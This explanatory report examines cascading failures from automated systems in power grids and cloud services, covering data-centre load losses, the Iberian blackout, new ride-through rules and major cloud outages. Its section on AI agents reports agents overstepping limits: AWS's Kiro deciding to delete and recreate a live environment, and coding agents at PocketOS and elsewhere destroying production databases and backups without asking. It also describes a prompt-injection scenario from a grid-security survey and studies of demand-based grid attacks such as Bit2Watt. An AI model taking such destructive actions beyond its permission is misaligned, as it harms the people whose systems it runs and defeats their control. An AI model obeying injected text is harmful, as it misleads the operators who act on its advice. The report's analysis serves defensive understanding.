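At 12:32:57 a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that linked several plants to the grid, and the grid lost 355 MW. The relay was measuring voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, while voltage on the transmission side was still within limits. About 20 seconds later, plants around Badajoz disconnected, removing a further 727 MW, and others followed within two seconds. Each loss removed some of the equipment that had been holding voltage down, so voltage rose again and reached the limits of more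 plants. By then the loss of generation was also lowering the grid's frequency. Automatic relays cut off customers to support the frequency, which tends to raise voltage further. The peninsula's grid collapsed less than half a minute after the Granada transformer disconnected.

Voltage rose in both Virginia and Spain, but frequency rose in Virginia, which lost demand, and fell in Spain, which lost generation. The chain in Virginia stopped after one or two steps because the remaining equipment could bring voltage down and the lost demand was small compared with the surrounding grid. Spain and Portugal had no such reserve of voltage control, and their links to France were too weak to keep the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. The comparison shows that the same feedback can black out two countries when voltage control is already poor, but not that Virginia came close to a collapse.

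Fixed-rule relays also drove the Iberian cascade. The panel's explanation rests on plant behaviour, protection settings and voltage control, and it needs no AI.

### What carries over to AI

In Virginia, the reclosing relay and the dip-counting UPS would each have passed if tested separately, and the problem appeared only when they were connected to the same wires. Replacing either device with a learned controller would not remove this problem, which also affected the three simulated neighbourhood batteries.

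One fault caused such a large loss of load because many data centres were close enough together to experience the same voltage dips and had similar enough settings to respond in the same way. A shared AI controller could make their responses even more similar.

However, such an event would be harder to diagnose if an AI were in control. NERC found the counting rule by talking to data-centre owners, who could state it in a few words. With a learned controller, investigators would have to test it on many slightly different versions of the event.

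A learned controller might also do better than a counter, because it could recognise the regular spacing of reclosing attempts on a single line and wait for them to end. But this would depend on its goal. If its developers trained it only to keep the servers running, that goal would do little to favour staying connected, because disconnecting early uses some of the site's diesel fuel while the grid bears most of the risk. Such a controller might even learn to disconnect after the second dip. The owners of today's counters have the same incentive, so better software alone would not solve the problem.

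The Virginia events provide no evidence about errors specific to AI, such as an agent making a rare and extreme choice or a model failing in weather it wasn't trained on. They also provide little evidence about how AI computing differs from other demand, since a UPS reacts to voltage in the same way whether its servers are training a model or storing photographs.

### Why grid planners did not see it coming

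Before a large customer connects, planners simulate faults on a computer model of the grid. The model can predict how a data centre will respond only if it includes details of the centre's UPS, cooling equipment and protection settings. NERC asked about this modelling in a Level 2 alert in September 2025, which also recommended better practices. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the resulting figures covered 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load, and that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it (77%) would respond to a disturbance.

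That number measures ignorance, and much of the load in question may ride through faults perfectly well. But planners cannot set aside reserves for a loss that is missing from their models. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that planning studies had predicted none of the unexpected losses of computational load that NERC had analysed since 2022. (Computational load is the regulators' term for demand from servers, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines.)

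Texas had the longest record of these disconnections. NERC reviewed 26 events there between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that cryptocurrency mines could lose between 17% and 95% of their consumption within milliseconds of an ordinary fault, according to POWER Magazine. That range is so wide that it is of little use to planners, but it shows that some mines already stayed mostly connected through the kind of fault that cut nearly all consumption at others.

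On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had found that most of the organisations that responded to its earlier alert lacked adequate procedures for these risks. The new alert set out seven essential actions. According to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, grid companies should, among other things, repeat their voltage and stability studies, verify that a site performs as built, coordinate its protection with theirs, and install recorders that capture its behaviour during faults. They should also study a site again when it expands or changes to another kind of computing, which matters for AI because a building's storage servers can be replaced with AI processors without any change to its grid connection.

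The alert went to companies registered with NERC, and their responses were due on 3 August, twelve days after the largest loss yet. Data centres were not registered. Utilities could ask a data centre for its UPS settings, but NERC had no authority over a site that refused.

### From requests to rules

On 16 July 2026, six days before that month's event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission in the United States, ordered NERC to file one or more mandatory standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026. All five commissioners supported the order. NERC also had to propose criteria for registering the loads by the same date and submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The dates were largely NERC's own. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) explains that the order made a voluntary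 timetable enforceable.

NERC narrowed its registration criteria while drafting them. Its April proposal covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*). The version that passed the final ballot in October raised those thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, a month before the deadline, and PJM filed a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

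Wharton describes NERC's first standards as covering connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models, including data on tripping and recovery. They will not require any data centre to stay connected through a dip. Minimum ride-through requirements will come in a later standard, which PJM expects in 2027. This order makes sense to the extent that a sound limit needs good data, but it leaves the rule that would have mattered most on 22 July until last.

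PJM decided not to wait and filed its own proposed rules on 16 November, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) summarises. In September, its head of system operations had told a planning committee that "this type of operation is unsustainable", the American Public Power Association reports. PJM also had a legal reason to hurry, because FERC had objected in June that its tariff contained no ride-through or ramp-rate requirements for large loads. If FERC approves the rules, they will take effect on 16 January 2027 for computational loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply.

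PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, shows what the grid operator had in mind two months before it filed. A site would have to stay connected for at least these times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
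| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

After a dip within these limits, the site would have two seconds to return to at least 90% of its consumption before the dip, unless studies showed that the grid needed a slower recovery. The worst dip of July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, about a quarter of the time in the bottom row, so this draft would have required a site to ride through all six dips.

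The draft has a separate rule for counting dips, which was a bigger problem than any single dip. It forbids schemes that disconnect a site merely because a certain number of dips has occurred. Where equipment limits make such a scheme unavoidable, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 line fault produced six in 82 seconds, so this minimum would just cover the reclosing sequence that Dominion's lines have followed twice. It would leave no margin if a second line failed in the same storm.

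The draft sets requirements for the point where the site connects to the grid and lets the owner decide how to meet them. It would therefore apply to an AI controller as much as to a relay, even though it was not written as a rule about AI.

Texas is further along. In November 2025 its grid operator, ERCOT, proposed voltage and frequency ride-through rules for large sites where at least half of the demand is electronic, according to conference slides from NERC (2026). *Large Load Risk*, an article by Texas RE's chief engineer, Henry, reports that the standard was recently adopted and that a draft NERC paper recommends it as a baseline. Texas has good reason to be first, because a loss of the same size changes its grid's frequency much more.

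### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asks that any guidance take into account the equipment's capabilities and limits, and it objects to rules that single out one industry. It also argues that data centres help the grid by encouraging investment in new power plants.

The point about equipment is partly right, and PJM's draft allows for it in several places. Cooling machinery may disconnect when voltage falls below 35% of normal. A site may reduce its consumption during a dip in proportion to the voltage, and below 50% it may reduce it as much as it needs to. PJM was also considering extensions for existing sites. Owners have a legitimate worry, because a UPS that stays on a bad supply for too long can put the servers at risk. But a limit of a quarter of a second is short compared with the minutes of battery power that many sites carry, and sites are allowed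 to use those batteries during the dip as long as they return to grid power afterwards.

The data centre industry's objection that it is being singled out has some support from NERC. Oil and gas sites have disconnected in a similar way, according to NERC's review, and a rule for computational loads would not cover them. PJM responds that generators faced similar treatment first. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, compared the data centres to wind and solar plants whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. "They should not disconnect from the grid", he said of the data centres, since the July fault had cleared normally. The comparison is good, although those guidelines were voluntary. The size and concentration of data centres also justify treating them differently, since no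 other kind of customer has taken 3,800 MW off PJM's grid in one morning.

The industry could more reasonably object that data centres are being asked to make nearly all the changes. Dominion's reclosing equipment produced the dips, and a longer pause between reclosing attempts would probably have kept many of the sites connected in 2024 at almost no cost. Grid companies could make that change line by line around data-centre clusters without waiting for FERC. It would not be enough alone. A storm can cause several separate faults in a minute, and rotary systems may disconnect after the first. Anyone able to cause dips on purpose could also do so regardless of the grid's timers. But the change could reduce the risk during the year that existing sites would be given to comply.

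That year matters because the load is growing quickly. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July event disconnected the equivalent of 38% of the present total. If the same share of 40,000 MW disconnected at once, the loss would be about 15,000 MW, and frequency would rise by roughly 0.37 hertz at the 2026 rate per megawatt. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because new sites will not all be close enough together to experience the same voltage dip. Sites that connect under the new rules should also be less likely to disconnect, provided that someone checks their settings.

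## What have cloud outages shown about automated systems acting on the same machinery?

Fixed-rule software, not AI, caused the largest recent cloud outages. At Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, two copies of one program wrote conflicting versions of an address record, and a clean-up task then emptied it. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than fourteen hours because the recovery overloaded other systems and automatic checks took working servers out of service. AI agents have also damaged live systems, but those incidents were smaller and each involved a single agent making a bad change.

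### Two programs and one address record

The record belonged to DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services rely on. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of machines that can answer. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and software updates them as machines fail or join.

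A program called the Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan listing where traffic should go and in what proportions. Another program, the Enactor, copies the plan into DNS. AWS runs three Enactors independently at separate sites, so that updates continue if one site fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, this sequence began:

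1. Enactor A passed its check and started applying a plan, but it ran unusually slowly and had to retry several records.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it to every record.
3. B started its clean-up task, which deletes plans much older than the one B has just applied.
4. A finally reached DynamoDB's main record and wrote its old plan over B's new one.
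5. B's clean-up task deleted A's plan because it was so old. The main record now contained no addresses at all.

AWS used version numbers, which normally prevent a race condition like this. But Enactor A compared versions only when it began the job, and the result was out of date by the time it wrote the record. Either a second check at the moment of writing or a clean-up task that could not delete a plan still in use would have prevented the failure. The race also needed at least two Enactors, which AWS ran only so that the system could survive the loss of one.

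Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. AWS does not specify which step failed. A likely explanation is that an Enactor first compares its plan with the active one, and there was no longer an active plan to compare it with. The Planner could still write correct plans, but they would have no effect.

The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m., but some of their internal tools had also stopped working. They had those tools running again by 1:15 and restored the record at 2:25.

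### How recovery made the outage longer

AWS's most serious difficulties came after that repair.

| Problem | Pacific time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs could not find DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Engineers restored the address record |
| New virtual servers failed to start | 2:25 to 10:36 a.m. | Engineers limited requests and restarted management software |
| Load balancers lost working capacity | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |

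AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. Management software checks in with each machine every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. Virtual servers that were already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

At 2:25 a.m. the software began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. This can continue indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that the software completes 100 renewals a minute, an attempt expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 machines need renewal at once. The first 1,000 succeed. The other 4,000 attempts expire while they wait, and repeat attempts join the back of the queue. If the software still spends time on the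 expired attempts, the repeats will also have expired by the time it reaches them, so it stays fully busy without completing any more renewals.

AWS had no established procedure for this state. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management software on selected hosts, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

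The next problem came from a backlog in the software that gives new servers their network settings. AWS's health-check system brought new servers into service before their settings arrived. The servers were healthy, but they failed some checks and passed others, so the system kept removing capacity from DNS and putting it back. This added to the system's workload and slowed it down, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service.

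This part of the outage closely fits the definition of automated escalation. The health checks treated another system's delays as hardware faults, and the response produced more apparent faults. The dip counters in Virginia's data centres had made a similar error with the grid's reclosing attempts.

Engineers ended the problem by switching off automatic failover at 9:36, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service. They left failover off for four and a half hours, during which a real failure would have needed a manual response.

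Other AWS services made their own shortages worse. Failed health checks caused machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, to shut down while replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It began doing so when no replacements were available, which left some customers' systems unusable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

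The AWS outage took the messaging service Signal down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the losses at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars. DynamoDB itself was unreachable for only about a fifth of the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage. Repairing the original fault faster would have helped, because fewer leases would have expired, but restarting services more gradually might have saved more time.

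### Errors that automation spread worldwide

AWS's outage began in one region, but on 12 November 2026 a defect in Microsoft's software spread around the world because traffic-management systems were working normally. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement of the company's early findings by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president.

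The defect was in the gateway servers that handle incoming traffic for Microsoft 365, the company's email and office services. Microsoft had introduced it in July with a fix for those servers, which then froze under certain loads. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had load-tested mainly weaker ones. The defect caused no trouble for three months. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic failover moved traffic for Teams, the chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists peak North American demand as a factor, and describes the combination as one the system could normally handle.

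When servers froze, the traffic-management systems sent their users to healthy ones, which then became more likely to freeze. If demand stays the same and is spread evenly, losing 14% of servers leaves the rest with about 16% more load than usual (1 ÷ 0.86), and losing 80% leaves them with five times their usual load. At worst, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies that figure to North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem kept them from working.

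The cascade took almost two hours, far longer than the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal, but people were still too slow. El Cronista reports that Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that it was short of servers rather than facing a spike in traffic. A shortage and a spike are easy to confuse because both raise the load on each working server.

Recovery then failed in much the same way as at AWS. Servers that came back were overwhelmed by waiting requests and froze again. Engineers had to take them out of service in groups, install a repair and return them gradually. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* reports that Exchange Online, the email service, was disrupted for 23 hours and 50 minutes and that some British hospitals cancelled operations. It also cites a loss estimate of about $7 billion. Financial Express' *Microsoft,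 AWS, Google Cloud* gives much lower estimates for insured losses, of $300 million to $500 million.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions made a routine query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query's output went into a file of inputs for a machine learning model that estimates whether each visitor to a site is a bot. The model normally used about 60 inputs. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 inputs, the limit for the software that loaded it, and the software crashed.

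Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new attacks. These rapid updates also spread the bad file across the network. At first only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which a different company hosts, went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped the automatic updates and installed an older file, and most traffic returned at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first failures.

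Some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots blocked real people. This is the closest that any of these outages came to an AI failure, although the model had bad input and wasn't itself at fault. It may also be more worrying than a crash for anyone who connects a model's output to automatic controls, because operators notice a crash within minutes but can mistake wrong scores for normal operation.

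Cloudflare had another outage in February 2026, when a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service. As in the AWS outage, software meant to remove old records deleted ones that customers were using.

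The power and cooling equipment that supports the software can fail in similar ways. Haranas also describes a cable fault that cut the utility supply to a Google data centre in London in October 2026, disrupting Google's services there for about six hours. Google partly blamed a misconfigured industrial controller, which had not verified both that the voltage was low and what position the breaker was in. The controller was operational technology following a fixed rule, and the missing check helped turn a local power fault into problems for banks and hospitals.

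### AI agents that changed live systems

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that shows customers what they are spending. The agent concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributes this account to four people. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, although that would have been normal.

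In its reply, Amazon disputes the interpretation and attributes the interruption to misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

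The two accounts are largely compatible, since Kiro chose the deletion and its permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a careless engineer with the same access could have done as much damage. But finding out whether an engineer would have been as likely to choose deletion would require error rates for comparable changes by people and by agents. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but gave no such rates. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which guards against bad choices as well as excessive permissions.

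Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more sharply about a second incident. Three employees told the newspaper that an older Amazon AI assistant had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected a part of Amazon outside AWS.

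Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the week's incidents and that only one had involved AI at all. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is correct, this is a small example of how a human in the loop can fail to catch an error, since the engineer made the change personally and still passed on the tool's mistake.

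The most destructive agent case with a detailed public account happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it without asking. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it used an access token meant for a limited purpose but carrying broad permissions. The cloud provider required no confirmation for the deletion, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The newest separate copy was months old.

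Afterwards the agent produced a statement that it had acted on unverified assumptions. Such statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible account of an error without any reliable record of what led to it. The token, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups explain the scale of the loss without any need to know how the agent reasoned.

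Three months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that it confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which was recovered from backups. Two cases are too few to show whether newer models make this mistake less often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker, so these two are not isolated. But Cyera sells security products for AI, and calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed safely.

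### Has any outage involved two AI systems in dispute?

None of these cases involved AI systems escalating against each other. Kiro and the agent at PocketOS each made a destructive change alone, and neither account describes another automated system reversing or adding to it. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* reports that when several large outages in November 2026 led to speculation about rogue AI agents, analysts at the research firm Forrester called them "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". Microsoft ruled out AI and a cyberattack as causes of its own outage.

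Conflicts of any kind between automated systems were less common than single errors that spread. AWS's Enactors clearly conflicted when they wrote incompatible plans to the same record, and another conflict arose when health checks treated late network settings as faulty servers. The lease backlog was an overload rather than a conflict. At Microsoft, one defect started a failure that traffic management enlarged, so the outage escalated automatically without a conflict. In Cloudflare's two outages, software distributed or carried out a single error too widely.

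Public evidence is much better for large outages than for small ones. AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare explained their worst failures in detail. But the Kiro incident became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS incident because the company's founder posted about it. A brief conflict between two agents inside one company could easily go unreported. It could also go unrecognised if the logs recorded both agents' actions under the names of the engineers whose permissions they used.

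There may also be more opportunities for such a conflict. Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* reports that Microsoft wants to resolve future problems within an hour and plans to use AI agents to help engineers find causes. Faster diagnosis would be valuable, since just establishing that servers were missing took three hours in November. Agents that only diagnose problems cannot make conflicting repairs. But a one-hour target leaves engineers little time to approve each repair. If Microsoft let the agents make repairs without approval, they would be changing the same servers as the automatic failover and traffic-management systems that spread the November outage.

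## Can an attacker set off such a chain on purpose?

No public report describes an attacker setting off automated escalation on a power grid, but an attacker could probably do so on a grid that is already weak. The automatic reactions that enlarged the accidents in Virginia and Spain were already in place, so an attacker would only have to cause the first disturbance. They could do this through the data an AI controller relies on, its instructions or permissions, or large blocks of electricity demand that other automatic systems react to. Most of the measured and simulated results concern demand.

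### False data

Someone who falsifies an AI system's input can influence equipment without access to that equipment. For example, operators use forecasts to schedule reserves hours or days ahead, as CSIS explains. If an attacker changed a few numbers in a weather feed and made the forecast 2% too low on a grid with 100,000 MW of demand, the scheduling software would start about 2,000 MW too little generation.

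Dispatchers would normally have hours to notice the error and start more plants, so the result would be extra cost, not automated escalation. The error would matter more on a day when the grid had already used up its reserves for another reason.

Fast controllers leave less time to intervene. If a cooling agent that responds within ten seconds received falsely low readings of the servers' power draw, it would cut the cooling. The processors would then overheat and slow down or switch off, and the grid would lose their demand. A local controller with its own limits, like the one in Google's cooling system, guards against this as long as the attacker has not also falsified its sensor readings. One bad input can also spread widely, as Cloudflare's accidental outage in November 2025 showed.

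### Misdirected instructions and borrowed permissions

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. An attacker can therefore get the model to treat text hidden in a document as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. A false statement in a trusted manual can also mislead the model without instructing it to do anything.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey from Australia's national science agency, describes how this might affect a grid. In its invented scenario, a transmission company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks like normal procedure but is unsafe, and an operator short of time accepts it. The action strains neighbouring equipment.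 Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays the diagnosis.

Something similar has happened without an attacker, according to Amazon, which said an outdated wiki page was behind one of its incidents in March 2026. A deliberately altered page could have had the same effect.

On the grid, an operator still has to carry out the assistant's advice, and conventional software can simulate a switching action before anyone takes it. Relays would still protect equipment afterwards. These are good barriers, but the operator is least reliable when there are many alarms and little time, which are the conditions Thapa and colleagues describe.

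An agent that can act by itself, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, removes the operator from the chain. An attacker who could steer such an agent could use its permissions without stealing a password. The damage would depend mainly on what the agent was allowed to change and whether anything else required confirmation.

The main contribution of Thapa and colleagues' survey is to sort these risks by how they develop, using five stages or conditions: new abilities for attackers and defenders, entry through data or suppliers, spread between connected systems, people's loss of effective control, and an organisation's limited capacity to respond. A conventional classification would label the corrupted manual as data poisoning and the operator's mistake as deception, which wouldn't explain how one document came to strain a neighbouring network.

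Thapa and colleagues also point out that a map of physical connections can miss the routes that a failure takes through a shared model or data supplier. The survey finds that researchers studying defences often assume they can inspect a model and test it offline, while infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running, may depend on a supplier's closed model and get few opportunities for testing. The survey is a qualitative synthesis, so it helps a utility look for weak points but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

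### The first demand studies: household appliances

An attacker who controls enough demand doesn't have to break into the grid, because relays and governors respond to a change in demand whatever its cause. The idea of attacking the grid through demand is older than the AI boom. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) credits Mohsenian and colleagues with introducing it for smart meters and large cloud servers.

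*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) assumed that an attacker had already taken over a large number of internet-controlled air conditioners, heaters and other appliances, and could switch them all on or off at once. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American regional grid, included more of the grid's protection systems, and reached a much milder conclusion.

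| Study | Simulated grid | Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine-node model of the western US grid | 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak | 1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | Regional grid with over 5,000 nodes | 1% | 822,000 | Frequency falls to 59.875 hertz and no protection acts |
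| Huang and colleagues | The same regional grid | 10% | Over 8 million | Relays disconnect 5% of demand and the grid stays up |

The first row is alarming mainly because the model grid is so small. At one kilowatt each, 90,000 air conditioners draw 90 MW. If that is 30% of demand, the model grid supplies about 300 MW. On a grid with 100,000 MW of demand, an attacker would need 30 million air conditioners to reach the same share of demand.

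Protection equipment accounts for much of the remaining difference. The nine-node simulation left out the relays that disconnect blocks of customers when frequency drops. When Huang and colleagues raised demand on that model by 15%, the generators stayed connected only if these relays were included. The Polish simulation also removed a line from service as soon as it was overloaded, whereas real relays allow more time for a small overload.

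The Polish result also surprised Huang and colleagues because operators have to keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of any one large plant, which is often more than 1% of demand. If a 1% rise in demand starts a cascade, the simulated grid was probably insecure before the attack.

In these simulations, automatic responses mostly shrink the disturbance, but thousands of customers lose power when the relays act. Huang and colleagues also found that the most powerful attacks could split the grid into three or more separate islands. Each would keep running but would be more vulnerable to the next fault.

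Their analysis assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly over the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) questioned that assumption using a 39-node model of the New England grid. Evenly spread attacks caused a blackout in at most about 4% of simulations. An attacker who knew the state of the grid and concentrated the extra demand where voltage was weakest succeeded many times as often, with fewer devices.

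The usual protection worked poorly against these attacks because it disconnected customers evenly across the grid, while the shortage was local and distant power plants couldn't make up the difference over long lines. However, an attacker would have to choose locations carefully, because only five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three gave a reasonable chance of success. Shekari and colleagues report that a modified scheme for disconnecting customers lowers the success rate. The percentages come from a small model, but location is likely to matter on larger grids too, because voltage problems are also local there.

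### Batteries and cloud data centres

Appliances are scattered among millions of owners, but a few companies control many grid batteries and data centres, which are also much larger. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (2026) reports estimates from Centrii, a London security firm, that hijacking 1,500 batteries in Texas (5.4% of the fleet) or 400 in Great Britain (about 29%) would cause a major blackout.

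Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, argues that the number of batteries matters less than the number of software platforms that control them. The account that an electricity trader uses to sell a battery's output can also control its power. If an attack moved more power than Britain's reserves could cover, frequency could fall to 48.8 hertz, where relays begin to disconnect customers. At that point, he says, "the system does the damage, not the attacker". The same kind of relays saved the grid in the simulations by Huang and colleagues, because they cause a limited outage to prevent a larger one.

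The Texas estimate looks low. Its batteries average about one megawatt, so 1,500 of them could remove about 1,500 MW of supply, and ERCOT already plans for the sudden loss of 2,805 MW. Even if every battery switched from full discharge to full charge, the change would be only 3,000 MW. Help Net Security raises other doubts. Centrii also suggests that 11 to 21 somewhat larger batteries could destabilise a regional grid, without reconciling the two estimates. Centrii's 92.1% probability of a major attack by 2031 comes from a simulation with assumed rates of compromise and growth, and no comparable attack has happened yet.

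In July 2026, three researchers at Zhejiang University in China published a more detailed study of data centres, *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026). They asked whether an ordinary cloud customer could disturb a power grid just by running programs. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, draws far more power when busy than when idle. The attacker in their study rents many GPUs and switches them very quickly between busy and idle. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, and can make the work resemble the training of a language model.

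The Bit2Watt researchers measured the changes in power on real GPUs but only simulated the destabilised grids, as The Hacker News' *New Bit2Watt Attack Could Let Cloud Tenants Disrupt Power Grids* (2026) points out. They also built a small test network that drew about 8 kilowatts, with six GPUs and roughly 40% of its power from solar equipment. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned some of the rest into slower distortion, which reached the grid connection.

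The largest effects appeared in the simulations. In a local grid with 1 MW of demand and 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels and batteries, 1,000 GPUs acting in perfect unison raised distortion of the current to 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%. The damping ratio fell from 0.46 with 200 GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow instead of dying away. Ji and colleagues argue that the disturbance could then return to the data centre and cause overheating or excess current, which would make protection systems shut down servers. In a separate simulation of a European transmission network, a disturbance of 2% of total load grew over 13 stages until 1,238 lines had disconnected and 81% of the load was lost.

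These results are best treated as an upper limit. Their most important assumption is perfect unison, which the paper acknowledges is still hard to achieve. The simulation also leaves out differences between individual GPUs. The printed formula for the GPU load ranges from −150 to +250 kilowatts. Taken literally, this means the GPUs feed power back into the grid for part of each cycle, which they can't do. The 400-kilowatt swing is also well above the 204 to 265 kilowatts that the paper's measurements imply for 1,000 GPUs of that model.

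Real events have also been milder. When PJM lost 3.8% of its demand in July 2026, no cascade of line outages followed. The comparison is imperfect, because PJM belongs to a much larger grid and a single loss of demand is different from a sustained oscillation.

*Rented Oscillations* (2026) reports a test in which researchers had permission to vary the workload on part of one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. In their laboratory about a kilometre away, which shared a substation with the machine, the voltage rose and fell by 0.2 volts, less than 0.1% of a 230-volt supply. The researchers call the effect modest and attribute this to the small share of the machine they used and to its batteries and flywheels. The test confirms that a computing job can affect the voltage outside the building, but it is far from showing that one could trip a neighbour's equipment.

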